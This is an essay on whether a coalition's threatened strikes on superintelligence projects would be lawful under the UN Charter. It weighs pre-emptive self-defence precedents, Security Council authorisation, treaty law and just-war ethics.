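The main rule is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, under which members must refrain from "the threat or use of force" against other states. Because the rule covers threats, the declaration could break the law even if it worked and no one used force. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave the usual test, which is that a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares have their six leaders announce that they "stand ready to react in their own self-defense". That wording suits a legal defence, but it doesn't settle whether bombing the data centre would be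 self-defence.

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), American legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions to the ban on force: the target state consents, the Security Council authorises the force, or a state is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. Supporters of the declaration rely mostly on self-defence.

### Self-defence before an attack

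Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On the strict reading, a state has to wait until the attack has begun. A training run that has harmed nobody is not an armed attack, so on this reading the coalition could not claim self-defence.

Other lawyers point out that Article 51 calls the right "inherent", and conclude that an older right to forestall an imminent attack survived the Charter. They usually trace this older right to the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that carried supplies to Canadian rebels. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the ship. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be proportionate.

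Few ASI projects would meet Webster's test when the coalition most wanted to act. If members can still try an embargo, they have a choice of means, and if they have spent a month debating satellite photographs, they have had time to deliberate. A project would come closer to meeting the test in its last days, but an attack would be least likely to work then.

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a looser test. A government would consider how probable an attack was, how much damage it would do, whether it belonged to a continuing pattern of armed activity, and whether there would be a later chance to stop it with less harm. It would not need to know exactly where or how the attack would come. The scale of the damage and the lack of a later chance strongly support the coalition's case. But experts disagree about the probability, and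 a company training a model has no record of armed activity. Bethlehem was also writing about armed groups such as al-Qaeda, not states. Critics objected that his principles replaced the practice of all states with the legal opinions of a few powerful ones.

President George W. Bush's administration went further in its 2002 National Security Strategy. In the chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, the White House conceded that lawyers had often looked for visible preparations, such as an army mobilising, before accepting pre-emption. It wanted to adapt the idea of imminence to terrorists and rogue states, which would give no such warning. PBS (2002) reported the administration's argument that a greater threat made inaction riskier, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy’s attack".

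Most governments never accepted this argument. A panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan answered in 2004 that a state with good arguments for preventive force should put them to the Security Council. A government that did accept the argument could easily extend it to ASI, where the possible harm is enormous and nobody knows when it would occur. Some scholars have since proposed letting states act against a grave but latent threat from AI-controlled weapons, though they acknowledge that the idea is controversial.

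All these tests assume that somebody is going to attack, but a government that lost control of its ASI would have caused an accident. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl explosion reached much of Europe, but no government claimed that the Soviet Union had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing dominance over other states through ASI can be considered an act of war. In law, however, the state would still have to choose to attack somebody once it had the system. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about AI in general, so a project openly aimed at conquest might be different.

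The builder might also be a private company. Some governments claim a right to strike an armed group in another country if that country is unwilling or unable to stop it. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, notes that this doctrine is controversial. It applies only when the group has carried out an armed attack, so a coalition could not use it to justify striking a company that had only trained a model.

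### How governments have judged such strikes

Israel defended its 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as self-defence. Twelve days after the attack, the UN Security Council strongly condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter in *Resolution 487* (1981). The Council also found that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspection. All 15 members, including the United States, voted in favour, according to the Council's voting record.

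The resolution is the best precedent against the coalition, but it leaves some room for argument. The Council stressed that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, whereas Israel had not joined. A defector that had thrown out inspectors would get less sympathy, especially from a Council whose members had all given up ASI. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government objected only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The Council also imposed no sanctions, so Israel suffered little for breaking the law.

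Governments have reacted more mildly since then. Hardly any condemned Israel's 2007 attack on the Syrian reactor. After bombing Iran in June 2025, the United States told the UN Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. The Council, where the United States has a veto, did not condemn the bombing. Some lawyers see these cases as signs that the law is loosening, but silence is weak evidence of that, because a government may say nothing out of dislike for the victim or fear of the attacker. In 2007, Israel also made no legal claim for other governments to accept or reject, since it didn't admit the attack.

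### Arguments and measures short of self-defence

Newer legal writing on AI gives the coalition's case some support, but it doesn't establish a right to attack. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a duty under the human right to life to regulate AI that could cause extinction. Even a legitimate aim, it argues, such as medical research or national defence, could not justify development that ended with humanity losing control and dying out. If so, a government that let a company build ASI would already be breaking the law. Other states may respond to a breach with peaceful countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, but the breach alone doesn't entitle them to use force.

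Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the law covers how wars start and how armies fight them but neglects the military preparations beforehand. He points out that engineers build legal and political judgements into military AI long before anyone uses it. His point is a good argument for extending the law to peacetime laboratories, but it does not give one state a right to attack another state's laboratories.

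A state facing grave and imminent peril can also plead necessity to excuse a breach of its obligations. In 1997, the ICJ rejected Hungary's plea of necessity in a dispute with Slovakia over dams on the Danube, but accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. This standard suits ASI better than Webster's test does, provided the coalition can prove that the peril is certain. However, necessity cannot excuse aggression, so the plea might cover an embargo that broke a trade treaty but would not cover an airstrike.

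Some sabotage may not count as a use of force. Corn and Jensen examine data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a rival uses to train its AI, and think it unlikely to qualify. It could still break a separate rule against coercing a state in matters that are its own to decide. They think much depends on the intended outcome, and that sabotage meant to dictate another state's actions may amount to coercion. The coalition would already have announced that it meant to make other states give up ASI, so it would find it harder than an attacker with no declared policy to claim that it had only slowed a competitor down.

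The coalition would have a weaker legal case if a cyberattack wrecked machinery, as Stuxnet did in Iran. Corn and Jensen note that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, although no state has formally said so.

### What the members can agree among themselves

Scher and colleagues invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter in Article XII of their draft treaty, but a treaty cannot enlarge the right of self-defence by mentioning it. It can, however, record the consent of the states that join. If the United States and China both joined, each would have agreed beforehand not to treat a measured strike on its own illegal project as aggression.

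States have given this kind of advance consent before, with bad results in Cyprus. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to act to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens. Cyprus denied that the treaty permitted force, and Turkish troops are still on the island. The MIRI draft improves on the treaty by forbidding permanent occupation. But a government under attack would probably insist that it had never agreed to the particular strike, or that it had withdrawn its consent.

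Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty is normally free of it unless the treaty provides otherwise. Article XV of the draft keeps former members subject to Protective Actions, so the coalition has a somewhat better claim against a state that joined and left than against one that never joined. Article 34 of the Convention prevents a treaty from creating obligations for an outsider without its consent. If the United States and China agreed that ASI built anywhere would threaten them, for example, their agreement would not take away any of India's rights.

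A bigger danger is that Article XII could void the whole agreement. Article 53 of the Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, meaning a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. Lawyers generally count the ban on aggression as one. Under Article 44, states cannot save such a treaty by deleting the offending part, so the chip limits and inspections would also be void. A court would probably try to avoid this by reading Article XII as permitting only force that the Charter already allows. The agreement would then survive, but it would give its members no new right to attack outsiders. Even without a conflict with a peremptory norm, Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty.

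The drafters could reduce the danger by stating that every Protective Action must comply with the Charter, or by moving the threat of force into a separate document. They should also add a duty to report immediately to the Security Council, as Article 51 requires of any state acting in self-defence. The draft's public statement would not meet that duty, because a state may delay it.

### The lawful route

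The Charter gives the Security Council much more freedom than it gives individual states. Under Chapter VII, the Council can act against any "threat to the peace" without waiting for an armed attack. It can order economic measures under Article 41, and authorise military force under Article 42 if it considers those measures inadequate. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to peace, so it could surely reach the same conclusion about a technology that its members expected to kill everyone.

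The Council has 15 members, and a decision of this kind needs nine votes. Any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it, although by long practice an abstention doesn't count as a veto. A coalition of all five would therefore need only four more votes. The six powers that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine include Germany and Japan but leave out France, which could block them on its own. A coalition of middle powers would need the superpowers it hoped to restrain to consent, or at least abstain.

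A permanent member can also veto the use of force against itself. A party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on using force under Chapter VII. China could therefore veto a strike on a Chinese project, and the United States a strike on an American one, so the lawful route is in practice open only against states without a veto.

Resolution 1540 shows how the Council could bind states that refused to sign a treaty. The Council adopted it unanimously in 2004, shortly after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. It required all states to deny support to terrorists and other non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to adopt laws and export controls to keep such weapons from them. Since UN members have to carry out the Council's decisions, these duties applied even to states outside the Non-Proliferation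 Treaty. Some governments complained that the Council's 15 members were legislating for the world.

A similar resolution could require every country to observe the coalition's limits on chips and training. Under Article 103, a state's duty to obey the Council would then override a contract or treaty that promised it more chips. But Resolution 1540 dealt mainly with non-state actors and did not authorise force against states that ignored it. A resolution on ASI would have to restrict governments' own projects, and the Council would still have to authorise any attack.

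The Security Council could authorise force in advance to save time, but it would need to word the resolution carefully. The United States and Britain cited Council resolutions from years earlier to justify bombing Iraq in 1998, and used similar reasoning when they invaded in 2003, which Russia, China and France rejected that year. After that dispute and the one over Libya, Russia and China would probably want any authorisation to name the targets, specify who decides that a breach has occurred, and expire on a fixed date.

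In a footnote, Scher and colleagues also suggest that states could explore making it a crime against humanity for a researcher to deliberately seek to build ASI at humanity's expense. That might frighten individual engineers more than an airstrike on an empty building would. However, the United States, China and Russia have never joined the International Criminal Court.

### Could an unlawful strike still be right?

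A person who expects everyone to die may reasonably care little about Article 51. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the standard modern work on the ethics of war, would let a state strike first if the other side clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel met these conditions in 1967, when Egypt had massed troops on its border. He rejected preventive wars fought merely to stop a rival from growing stronger.

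An ASI project could satisfy the third condition without satisfying the first, since its builders may want to do something good, such as cure cancer. Philosophers disagree about whether it is permissible to kill an innocent person who endangers others by accident, and a strike could also kill cleaners and electricians who did not know what the building was for. A strike would be easier to justify if it came at night or after a warning, though a warning would also give the builders time to move the model.

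David Luban argued in 2004 that a general right of preventive war would permit far too many wars, since two rivals could each cite the other's growing power as a reason to attack. He would allow a narrow exception when a state was the likely victim of a militaristic state that had a violent record and was building the means to attack. The declaration needs a different exception, because its supporters would also strike a peaceful democracy that was building superintelligence. They could reply that their exception is even narrower, since it concerns one technology and requires coalition members to give up that technology themselves.

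The exception might not stay narrow. Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* warned that a broad doctrine of pre-emption "carries serious risks". President Putin illustrated some of them in 2022, when he cited Article 51 and a future threat from NATO to justify invading Ukraine. A government that wanted to destroy a rival's computer industry could likewise claim to have found an ASI project, and outsiders would struggle to check. Under *Article XII* from If Anyone Builds It, the earlier version of the draft, the council that reviewed each strike would have to report to a conference of all the members, which would at least make a dishonest strike harder to cover up.

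If extinction were nearly certain without an attack, it would be hard to argue that governments should obey the UN Charter and let everyone die. At a 10 per cent risk, the moral case for attacking is still serious, but so is the danger of setting a precedent that other states could abuse for decades. Both are good reasons to seek the Security Council's authorisation early, before any government has to choose between obeying the law and attacking.

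### How legality affects the threat

A defector would not expect a court to protect it. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto any attempt by the Council to punish them. The law matters more for its influence on the people whose help the coalition needs.

A coalition with no convincing legal case might lose bases, airspace, intelligence or public support. When the United States attacked Libya in 1986 after a terrorist bombing in Berlin, Margaret Thatcher let American bombers use British bases only after pressing Washington to justify the raid as self-defence. France and Spain refused to let the bombers cross their territory, so they had to fly a much longer route. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter found in 2004 that American presidents' approval rose more during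 a crisis when the Security Council backed them. A defector that knew this would try harder to win over lawyers and parliaments in coalition countries, and would have more reason to hope the threat was empty.

Legality also affects how dangerous an attack would be. If the strike were unlawful, the defector could claim a right of self-defence against the coalition, and its allies could lawfully help it. If the Security Council had authorised the strike, Article 2(5) of the Charter would forbid other UN members to help the defector. A nuclear-armed protector might ignore that rule, but the rule would give it an excuse to stay out.

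A coalition that declared it would break the law might seem more determined, because it would be accepting damage to its reputation. But the declaration would also make its promise to leave compliant states alone less credible. A small country deciding whether to surrender its chips would have to trust the coalition to obey the limits in Article XII, even though the coalition had said that the limits in the Charter no longer applied.
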